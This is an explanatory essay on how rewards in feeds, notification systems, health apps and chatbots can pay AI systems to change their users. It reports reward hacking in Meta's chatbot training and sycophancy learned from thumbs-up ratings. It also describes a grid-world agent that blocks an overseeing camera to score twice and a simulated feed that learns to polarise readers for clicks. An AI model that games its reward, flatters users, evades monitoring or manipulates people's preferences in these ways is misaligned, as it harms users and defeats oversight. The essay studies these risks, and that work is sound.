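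The team expects this proxy to get worse as the trial goes on. In the first months, people probably need the app to find low-salt food. By the last month, someone who has learned what to buy may no longer open it. The program would count that as a failure to respond and send fewer notifications, even though a reminder might still help the person keep the habit. The researchers accepted this because fewer notifications also burden people less.

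The opposite error, in which messages raise the reward without affecting anyone's diet, would be worse. Tapping a notification normally opens the app, so the program would get full reward each time a person tapped one, glanced at the app and ordered the same salty meal.

The trial guards against this by using salt intake as its main comparison. It tests whether people who have the app and its notifications cut down on salt more than people who have the app alone. If the program increases app use but salt intake stays the same, the researchers will be able to tell. The trial was still unfinished when they described it in November 2025.

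### Notifications that bring people back

Commercial systems have a similar measurement problem, but use of the app is often itself the operator's goal. Facebook's older notification filter predicted whether a person would click and whether a "meaningful interaction" would follow, then combined the predictions into a score. *Horizon* (2018), which describes the company's reinforcement learning platform, says that this approach missed both the long-term value of a notification and its incremental value, meaning what it added beyond what the person would have done anyway.

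The replacement rewarded interactions and activity on Facebook and penalized each notification sent. For every candidate notification, the program estimated the discounted reward from sending it and from dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. Someone who opened Facebook every hour anyway might be very likely to click, but the notification would add little, so the program could drop it.

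The penalty resembles the one in Oralytics, but it applies to every notification and its stated purpose is to control volume. A separate controller adjusted the sending threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the previous system's. The penalty and the controller limited the number of notifications, and the learning mostly affected who received them and when.

Facebook observed a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions but gave no figure. A similar program for people who manage Facebook pages raised daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering notification quality, whereas earlier systems had lowered quality to increase activity. For one Facebook dataset, the platform estimated from logged data, without measuring the actual gain, that a new policy would earn 1.5 to 1.8 times the reward of the old one.

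Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a task needs reinforcement learning by testing whether actions affect some feature of the state that helps predict reward. If no such feature exists, a bandit is enough. For notifications, much of the state describes a person, so if the task passes the test, sending or dropping a notification changes something about that person or their recent activity that affects later reward. The test doesn't show whether such a change is good for the person, and it treats a new interest and a new compulsion the same way.

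*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls Horizon, now eight years old, the clearest public account of the infrastructure behind such a system. Other operators have published less. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues at Twitter used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and *Is now a good time?* reports better user retention in a live experiment. They worried that users annoyed by too many notifications might turn them off.

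Duolingo, the language-learning company, chose a reward closer to its product's purpose. In 2020 it described a bandit that selects the wording of daily practice reminders and is rewarded when the learner completes a lesson. Its research site has released data on 200 million of these reminders, including whether each person responded within two hours.

Learners with long streaks of daily practice tend to complete a lesson whatever the reminder says, so reminders written for them look more effective than they are. The engineers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also found that new reminders worked better than familiar ones, so they lowered the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently and let the score recover over time. The recovery follows the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses to schedule vocabulary.

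Duolingo reported that more learners completed lessons more often, and that tens of thousands of new learners returned. Its blog post gives no percentages. A completed lesson is better evidence of learning than an opened app, but a learner can protect a streak by rushing through an easy lesson.

### Feeds that count the rest of the session

A recommender that learns only from clicks treats each item separately. Some operators use REINFORCE to credit an item for what happens later. This algorithm raises the probability of an action according to the reward that follows it. YouTube described a recommender of this kind in 2019 that used clicks and watch time as feedback. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) shows how the method works when the reward covers a whole session.

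Suppose a person watches a short cooking video and then three longer ones. The first video gets credit for its own reward plus the discounted rewards of the other three. If this happens often, the recommender learns to show the short video early, even if few people would choose it for its own sake.

The difficulty is that the recommender has to learn from sessions that an older policy produced. The solution is to weight each record by how much more likely the new policy is to take the same actions:

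weight = (new probability ÷ old probability), multiplied over the steps in question.

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to show each of three items, the record gets a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and if it is half as likely, the weight is 1/8. Over many steps, a few unusual sessions can dominate what the recommender learns. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to keep horizons short, apart from any concern about influence.

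If the reward stops at the end of the session, the system gets no credit for bringing the person back tomorrow. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has addressed this by training a recommender to shorten the time between visits. This training favors whatever brings people back soonest, including building a habit of checking the app.

### Chatbots and the trouble with thumbs-up

Chai, a companion chatbot company, was an early user of rewards of this kind. It trained a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to favour those that would keep the user talking. The most detailed recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement.

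Trained annotators, rather than users, compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the main reward. Other models predict what users will do, such as sending another message within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. The team uses those predictions to help select example replies for training, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

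Thumbs-up ratings turned out to be a poor target for several reasons. Users often don't rate a useful clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The proportion of positive ratings also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can predict ratings well from the activity alone, whatever the quality of the reply.

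Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured two things:

- *Breadth* is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged, averaged over all users.
- *Depth* is the amount of engagement per user, counting only users who engaged at least once.

Depth can mislead on its own. If 50 people chat for 10 minutes and 50 chat for 2, the average is 6 minutes. If a new version drives away half of the light users, the average rises to about 7.3, although nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

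Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. One raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and another raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. These are large effects for changes to a product already in use, but they cover only a week, and Duolingo's experience with new reminders suggests that some of the gain could come from novelty.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. Real users engaged no more often, and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, with a surge in emoji as one visible symptom. The team now treats a win rate above 65% on a reward model as a warning.

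The training algorithm improves only the next reply, given the conversation so far, so it cannot plan to change a user over several weeks. But the company then judges each version by a week of engagement and uses the results to build the next one. If a version happened to make people more attached to their characters, that would count in its favour. The engineers' experiments can therefore select for some longer-term effects that the algorithm cannot.

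Meta also tracked refusals, tone, formatting, safety and how well replies followed the character's instructions. Across the versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. Those figures describe the replies, while the success measures for users were breadth and depth, which can't show whether someone's evening was pleasant or lonely.

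### What each reward misses

Each of these signals can rise without any benefit to the user, or fall even though the user has benefited.

| Reward | Example | Can rise without benefit if the user... | Can fall despite benefit if the user... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing quality | Oralytics | Brushes one side of the mouth | Brushes with another toothbrush |
| App opened within 30 minutes | LowSalt4Life 2 | Taps the alert and eats as before | Has learned to choose low-salt food |
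| Completed lesson | Duolingo | Rushes an easy lesson to save a streak | Practises with a friend instead |
| Click | Facebook's older filter | Falls for a misleading headline | Learns enough from the preview |
| Watch time | YouTube | Keeps watching out of inertia | Finds the answer in a short video |
| Return visit or daily use | Kuaishou, Twitter | Checks the app compulsively | Has what they came for |
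| Thumbs-up | Meta's characters | Enjoys being flattered | Gets a useful question in reply |

Operators have a reasonable case for preferring retention to clicks. A misleading headline can win a click, but a person who feels cheated may not come back. Returning also takes time that people could use for other things, which suggests that they value the app. A system rewarded for retention has to take annoyance into account, as Twitter's did, because a user who turns off notifications is harder to reach. Nie and colleagues make a similar argument on a smaller scale when they treat a user's next message as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content".

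Duolingo's *Time Spent Learning Well* describes a metric that favours sessions that help people learn, especially those that move them forward through the course. It cites an independent study that found the number of completed lessons to be the strongest predictor of learning gains. This is better evidence than most operators offer, but it doesn't show that completing more lessons causes the gains, since keen learners probably both finish more lessons and learn more from each.

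The case for rewarding retention is strongest where using the product is most of the benefit, as with a comedy channel or a long language course. It is weaker where users should eventually stop needing the product. For example, if a stop-smoking app still has all its users after five years, it has probably failed them. Rewarding retention also assumes that people come back because they are glad they came last time, but they may come back out of habit, loneliness or fear of losing a streak.

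Even a reasonably good measure of value can stop tracking value once a system optimises for it. Before version 12, Meta's reward model was a useful guide to what users would find engaging, but training hard to maximise its scores made it unreliable. Meta noticed because it measured engagement separately. To notice if engagement similarly stopped tracking value, an operator would need a separate measure of value, such as whether frequent users are glad they spent the time.

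## Checking whether the objective pays for changing the user

A developer can catch some of these problems before training anything. Once the state, actions, reward and horizon are specified, the developer can check whether a system could get more reward by changing the people who use it. One way is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path to the reward that runs through the user's preferences. Another is to calculate the best policy and compare it with doing nothing. Both methods rely on the developer's assumptions about people, so they can show which behavior would be rewarded under those assumptions, but not what a trained system has learned to do.

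### Drawing the path from recommendation to reward

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards, and circles are everything else that matters. A solid arrow from X to Y means that Y depends on X. A dashed arrow from X into a decision means that the system can use X when making that decision.

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw one for a feed. The simplest version contains only what the program records. The program uses the current state, S₁, to choose a recommendation, A₁. S₁ and A₁ determine the next state, S₂, which includes whether the person clicked. The program then calculates the reward, R₁, by comparing S₁ with S₂.

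This version leaves out the interests that a person's recorded behaviour does not reveal. Alice and Bob, the students who clicked on the same articles for different reasons, look identical to the recommender, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle, θ, for these hidden interests. Interests affect clicks, so an arrow runs from θ to the next state. What people read can change their interests, so another arrow runs from each recommendation to the next value of θ.

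The finished diagram contains two kinds of path:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₁. The system recommends an article, the person clicks, and the click brings a reward.
- A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂. The recommendation changes the person's interests, the new interests lead to a click on the next article, and that click brings a reward.

Designers want the system to earn its reward from clicks on what it has just recommended, and usually don't want it to earn reward by changing θ. Adding reading time to the reward changes the diagram slightly but leaves the path through θ in place.

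A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on any circle that lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Despite the name, this means only that the system could affect its reward through that variable. It has an *instrumental goal* to change the variable in a particular way if doing so would also raise its expected reward. If no path runs through θ, the diagram rules out an instrumental goal to change θ. A path through θ isn't enough to establish such a goal, because whether changing θ raises expected reward depends on the users. For example, changing users' interests doesn't increase a feed's clicks if all interests bring equally many.

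Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to give two definitions of user tampering:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at some point.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

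A problem can make tampering learnable without a trained system exploiting it, for example because the system had too little data. Analysis on paper can show at most whether tampering is learnable. To check for exploitation, a researcher has to delete the arrow from recommendations to preferences, retrain the system and compare the results. That is possible with simulated users, such as the ones Kasirzadeh and Evans built, but not with real people.

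The definition of exploitation also covers considerate and helpful actions. Suppose a walking app learns to hold back a message because it would irritate the user. If messages had no effect on how people felt, the same training would have produced an app that sent it. So if θ includes irritation, the app exploits tampering. So does a stop-smoking coach that spends a session building up someone's confidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the definition for feeds, where this kind of difference looks suspicious. In a health app, it is better used to find the states in which the policy depends on changing the person, so that someone can review them.

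The diagram helps a health developer in a similar way. For Sam, the smoking coach, one path runs from the message to whether the smoker wants to do the activity, then to their effort and the reward. That path is the reason for having a coach. But the message could also lead to effort and reward through fear of disappointing the coach, or through a belief that experts are always right. Drawing the diagram makes the developer list these variables and ask whether users would be happy for the system to work through each one.

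### Why the feed is not tampering with its reward

Researchers had already studied *reward-function tampering*, in which a system interferes with how it scores its own results. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat a user's preferences as a feed's reward function, even though the user decides what earns a click, and that this mistake leads people to the wrong remedies.

In reward-function tampering, the system is still learning what it should value. It cannot change the correct standard, but it scores itself by its current estimate of that standard. For example, a cleaning robot might learn what counts as tidy from its owner's answers. If it asks only when the lights are off, it will estimate that the owner has low standards and score its own work highly, even though the owner's standards haven't changed.

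A feed's reward function, by contrast, is fixed. A click might count as 1, and no recommendation can change that. Recommendations change how likely the person is to click, which is part of the transition from one state to the next. There is also no separate, fixed standard, because the feed changes the preferences it should serve. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore classify user tampering as tampering with the environment.

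This rules out three remedies that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed for reward-function tampering. All three assume that the hidden preferences leave no trace in the next state, but a feed's state consists largely of such traces, in the form of clicks. Without them, the system could not learn which recommendations work.

Another remedy that might work here too is to estimate what a person likes first, then reward the system for the clicks this estimate predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. Changing the person then doesn't increase the reward, because the prediction stays the same. But someone who takes up politics on their own would keep getting a feed chosen for their old interests. To fix this, the developer would have to update the estimate for changes that would have happened anyway, but not for changes the feed caused.

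### Comparing the best policy with doing nothing

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this distinction a mathematical form. They extend the MDP to a *dynamic-reward MDP*, which has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person would judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

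Sam's state included whether a smoker wanted to do an activity. Carroll and colleagues argue that putting preferences into the state of an ordinary MDP like this tends to settle an ethical question by default. An ordinary MDP has one reward function, and the obvious way to use it is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. With a separate reward function for each set of preferences, the developer has to decide which preferences count: those the person had at the start, has now, or will have at the end. After making that choice, the developer can convert the problem back into an ordinary MDP and solve it in the usual way.

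To say that a system influenced someone, we need something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use four definitions:

- The *inaction policy*, π₀, always does nothing.
- *Natural drift* is the way the person's cognitive states would develop under the inaction policy. Formally, it is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on.
- A policy *influences* the person if it leads to a different distribution.
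- An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy π* influences the person, so that P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

The word "every" matters. If two policies tie for best and one of them leaves natural drift alone, the developer can choose that one.

Under these definitions, a system can influence someone by preventing them from changing. If a player would have lost interest in a game by spring, but the game's alerts keep them interested, the alerts have influenced the player.

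The definitions require a clear account of what counts as doing nothing. For a walking app, that means sending nothing. A feed has to show something, and in one example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems change preferences, adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, and that minimal intervention is right only in some contexts. The developer also has to decide what belongs in θ. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, but few people would call that a change of preference. Growing tired of reminders could reasonably be classed as a change of preference or as a temporary state like being full.

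An influence incentive is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose a developer rewarded a system only for acting at random. The reward would not depend on users, so no path to it would run through θ. But if random content shifts people's interests, the best policy influences them, and the objective creates an influence incentive. The objective of a bandit whose alerts leave people checking their phones compulsively also creates one. Its best policy produces a habit that would not have formed otherwise, even though no path to its reward runs through that later habit.

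Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are usually harmless. The drawback for health apps is that almost any effective programme will meet this definition.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob scores each action as follows.

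| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually add up engagement as it happens, so the Bob of each moment scores that moment. He starts with his original views. If the system shows conspiracy content at every step, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. Over a horizon of H steps, its total is

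−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Influencing Bob earns a positive return once the number of steps, H, is greater than 2, while doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction earns 20, so the best policy leaves Bob alone. With three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction earns 30. With three or more steps, every best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Natural drift would have left his views unchanged, so the objective creates an influence incentive.

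Discounting gives much the same result. With discount factor γ and no fixed end, influence is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and inaction is worth 10/(1 − γ). Influence is better when γ is above 0.55. At 0.85, the value Albers and colleagues used for Sam, influence would be worth about 467 and inaction about 67.

The table also shows how each version of Bob scores the other version's situation. The original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, and he scores constant exposure at −100 per step. The conspiracy theorist scores it at 100 per step because he always wants the content, even if he were to lose his beliefs. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such problems *normatively ambiguous*.

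Most readers will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, leaving her alone scores 10 and a nudge scores −100. A nudge gives her energy, after which another nudge scores 100 and leaving her alone scores −100. Again, nudging has the higher total score from the third step. This time, many people would side with the changed Diana, who is glad that the trainer persisted.

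The two problems have identical states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike. If it is wrong to convert Bob and right to nudge Diana, every such rule gives the wrong answer for at least one of them. Mathematical analysis of these problems can show that an objective rewards changing someone, but not whether the change is therapy or manipulation.

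One could object that the descriptions are incomplete, because a full model would include whatever makes conspiracy content worse than exercise, such as whether the beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that nobody knows how to express all the morally relevant facts as numerical scores, and that a system learning from people's responses could easily end up with similar numbers in both cases. The developer of a narrow app, such as a walking app, can handle the problem by hand because there are only a few kinds of change to judge. A general feed or chatbot can influence people's hobbies, politics, friendships and diet, and no one can review every case in advance. Diana's case is not simple either, because she may have a good reason to rest, which the trainer would be overriding.

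Another objection is that Bob does gain from the change if the scores are right, since 100 per step is a lot. This assumes that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale and can sensibly be added. Carroll and colleagues give an example that casts doubt on this assumption. A person in their original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states they would prefer the system to do nothing. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 and influencing throughout earns 180, because the person scores both actions higher in the changed state. A feed that learned from ratings could similarly be rewarded for putting people in a generous mood that they would rather not be in.

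### What a longer horizon changes

Bob is safe from a system that looks two steps ahead but not from one that looks three steps ahead. This example favors a short horizon, but Carroll and colleagues show that the horizon has three effects, and not all of them favor shortening it.

Lengthening the training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If persuading someone takes ten steps, a five-step training interaction ends before the system can do it. A longer horizon still allows every kind of influence that was possible at a shorter one.

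A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, as with Bob, because the system has more steps in which to recover the rewards it gave up while changing the person.

Finally, influence that raises rewards immediately may reduce them later. A longer horizon includes those later losses in the objective, while a short one can leave them out.

An example in the paper's appendix shows all three effects. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, like an enthusiasm that wears off. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person's preferences. The totals for longer horizons are as follows.

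| Horizon | Doing nothing | Influencing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

A developer who checked this problem only at horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive to influence the user, and could easily miss the incentive that appears in between. The appendix also contains a contrived case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction is best at every even one.

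For one class of problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always leads to influence. The person has two possible sets of preferences, old and new. Nothing happens by chance. One particular action, taken in one particular state, changes the old preferences to the new ones, and the change is permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s and preferences θ. As before, the person's preferences at each step determine the score for that step. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change. If there is a policy π such that

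r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(ρ, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies ρ that never change the person and ε is a positive number, then every best policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost while producing it is also fixed. Afterwards the system gains, on average, more than ε per step, which eventually outweighs any fixed loss. Suppose that a user brings in a reward of 1.0 per day now and would bring in 1.1 after a change that loses 30 in total to produce. The system recovers the loss 300 days after the change. The condition does not depend on whether the user is better off.

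Real people have more than two sets of preferences, behave less predictably and can change back, so the theorem does not apply directly to any app. It does not even apply to Bob, because he recovers when the system stops. The theorem also assumes no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 per day for ever is worth only about 10, so a change that loses 30 to get it would never be worthwhile. A developer can use the same arithmetic to estimate how large the loss would have to be for a change not to be worthwhile at a given discount factor.

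Clickbait, the use of misleading headlines, is the standard case in which a short horizon does worse. Suppose that it earns g more than ordinary news today but, because readers then trust the feed less, loses ℓ at each later step. A system with horizon H prefers clickbait only if

g > (H − 1)ℓ.

When H is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so any gain is enough. As H grows, the later losses count for more, and ordinary news becomes the better choice. In Bob's case, the loss comes first and the gain later.

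Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. They also warn that a longer horizon could allow a system to discover how to make people addicted, which takes longer to produce reward. This example is hypothetical, and they say it is still unclear whether real recommenders find harmful long-term strategies. But their examples support well their general conclusion that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

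### The case for keeping systems short-sighted

Some researchers still recommend short horizons. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argue that a learner that counts only its present reward has no incentive to change its users, because the change could only improve its future results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on the same idea. At each step, the system maximizes

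immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still take actions that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea. It does not learn them by finding out what pays. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a system has a control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but on no later state or reward. In the diagram of the feed, this removes the path from today's recommendation through tomorrow's preferences to tomorrow's click.

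The researchers tested the effect of the horizon in a small grid world. A program must push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the program first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the program did the task as intended. The longer the horizon, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, a one-step horizon was sometimes too short to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a middle range of horizons that gave good results without the program blocking the camera. The experiment supports the general argument about horizons, but it does not measure any effect on people because the grid world has no users.

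The most obvious objection is that much harmful influence needs only one step. Examples include clickbait and flattery, since a chatbot that agrees with someone can get a thumbs-up at once. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with this. Krueger and colleagues note that lacking an incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments, but it means a short-sighted system can still change people by accident.

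It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, learners that were supposed to ignore the future sometimes acted for later gain, particularly when an outer training process selected among them. Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary way this can happen, which depends on what the system predicts. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a whole viewing session will last after each possible video, then shows the video with the highest prediction. YouTube was optimizing session watch time in this way in 2016. The recommender makes one choice at a time and does no explicit planning. But its predictions come from sessions in which an earlier version chose the later videos, so they include the effects of those choices. The company deploys the new recommender, collects more sessions, updates the predictions and repeats.

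Each round improves the policy based on what the previous policy did next. This is a standard way to solve an MDP, and Carroll and colleagues show that it ends at the same policy as full reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough. The effective horizon is then the length of the session, even if the algorithm isn't called reinforcement learning. In practice, predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. How much this weakens the effect is unknown.

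The remaining drawback is lower performance, because a system that learns only strategies its overseers understand will miss good ones they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend their method for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still limited and closer monitoring was a better first step.

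Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise for feeds. One part of the system would represent the user and would not use reinforcement learning, while other parts would plan ahead on behalf of groups such as content creators. This would stop the part that represents the user from planning to change them. But creators benefit when users develop an interest in their work, so a part that planned for creators might still learn to change users' preferences.

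### What follows for bandits in health apps

These papers are mostly about feeds and general AI systems, but their arguments also apply to the bandits that most health apps use. A walking app that counts only the steps in the half hour after each decision gives a morning message no credit for steps at midday. The app therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the person's attitude to walking, although its messages may still change that attitude as a side effect.

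This protection depends on how long a step lasts. A bandit maximizes reward over one step, but if the reward is "still using the app after 30 days", that step lasts a month, which gives the user plenty of time to form a habit. If the developers also keep updating the bandit with data from its own users, the argument about session watch time applies, and the bandit may come to behave like a system that plans a month ahead. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. By that standard, the rewards in HeartSteps and LowSalt4Life 2, which cover 30 minutes, are much safer than a monthly retention target.

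Many health bandits also include a term for delayed effects, and the source of that term matters. Experts set the penalty in Oralytics, so it resembles the approval in Farquhar and colleagues' method, where people also judge the later effects of actions. The HeartSteps term does not resemble that approval, because the program estimates it from data. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcomes of actions, their system again learned to cheat over several steps, even though it was still optimizing one step at a time.

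The danger is small for HeartSteps because its delayed term depends on little more than the number of recent messages, so the program can mainly learn how to space them out. The risk would grow if developers added inputs such as the user's mood, loneliness or attachment to the app and let the program learn how each one affects later reward. The program would then have most of what it needs to plan changes in those states, even if its developers still called it a bandit.

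Teams can also lengthen the horizon by choosing between versions of an app based on their later results, as Meta did with its week-long chatbot tests. This is desirable in a health trial that selects on blood pressure or on whether people have stopped smoking. But selecting on app use can favour versions that make users dependent, even if the bandit in each version optimises only for immediate reward.

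A health app can still plan ahead. A reasonable approach is to let it plan for changes that users have asked for, such as greater confidence that they can quit, and to keep other changes out of its long-term reward. Experts can then add terms to the reward for the delayed effects they understand, as the Oralytics team did. The drawback is that the app will not discover helpful kinds of influence that nobody thought of. This could be a serious drawback in a field where experts often guess wrong about which messages work.

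## Testing what the trained system does to simulated users

A trained system may never find the behaviour that its objective rewards, or it may find something nobody thought of. A developer can learn more about how the system behaves, without putting real people at risk, by training it on simulated users, which are programs that respond to messages or recommendations according to rules or instructions the developer writes.

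The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Build simulated users whose preferences can move in response to what the system does.
2. Train the system on them and record its policy.
3. Train it again in the same way on users who are identical except that their preferences stay fixed.
4. Compare the two policies.

If the system acts differently in some state after the two runs, it has probably learned to use the movement in users' preferences. Training involves chance, so the developer should repeat both runs several times. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison to define exploiting user tampering, although their experiment reports only the run in which preferences move.

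### A feed that learns to polarise its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed that makes 30 recommendations to one reader. Each time, the program picks an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns 1 if the reader clicks. The five types of reader start with these click probabilities:

| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
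|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The program has no access to these numbers. Its state records only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the reader clicked.

Readers change in only one way. When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to a cap of 0.75. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists do not change. The rule is based on studies by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

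Polarising a reader can increase the total number of clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises a strong-left reader's probability of clicking left-wing articles by 10%, an invented figure. Without polarising this reader first, showing them 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get less than one click from those seven but raise the probability to its cap. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

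Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the program by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They chose the basic version over the deep-learning version common in industry because the basic one provably converges towards the best policy. They then ran 10,000 sessions with each type of reader and compared the program with two simpler recommenders. One always chose at random, and the other chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then kept to whichever source had earned the most clicks per article.

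With left-wing readers, the trained policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of reader. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these readers rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. With right-wing readers, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped, while centrists got recommendations that matched their original tastes. The same phases appeared with four types of reader that were not used in training.

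The program's behaviour in the second phase is hard to explain unless it had learned to use polarisation, because it gave up clicks after it had identified the reader's tastes. The centrists are a rough control, since nothing could polarise them. But they started with different tastes from the other readers, so a second training run with polarisation switched off would have been better evidence.

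The simple recommender that settled on one source earned about as much as the trained program. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a safer one earned nearly as much. However, about three of that recommender's ten random choices would come from the opposing source, so it polarised readers too, by accident. A recommender that never showed opposing articles would better show how much the feed gained from polarisation.

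The study shows that if recommendations polarise users, a standard algorithm can learn this from clicks alone and take it into account when planning. It can't show whether real feeds polarise people, because the researchers wrote polarisation into the simulator.

### Short-sighted learners that act for the future

The polarising feed had a long horizon, whereas Krueger and colleagues tested learners that were meant to maximise only their immediate reward. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. A learner that counts only its immediate reward should always defect, so regular cooperation means that later rewards are affecting its behaviour.

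Ordinary learners passed. The next test added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate. Learners that happen to cooperate tend to have higher rewards when the method compares scores, so their copies spread, even though no single learner plans ahead.

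A simple form of Q-learning failed in three of five runs without any such selection. A learner that cooperated at the previous step usually cooperates again, so it often receives the delayed reward when it is cooperating again. It then credits that reward to its current choice.

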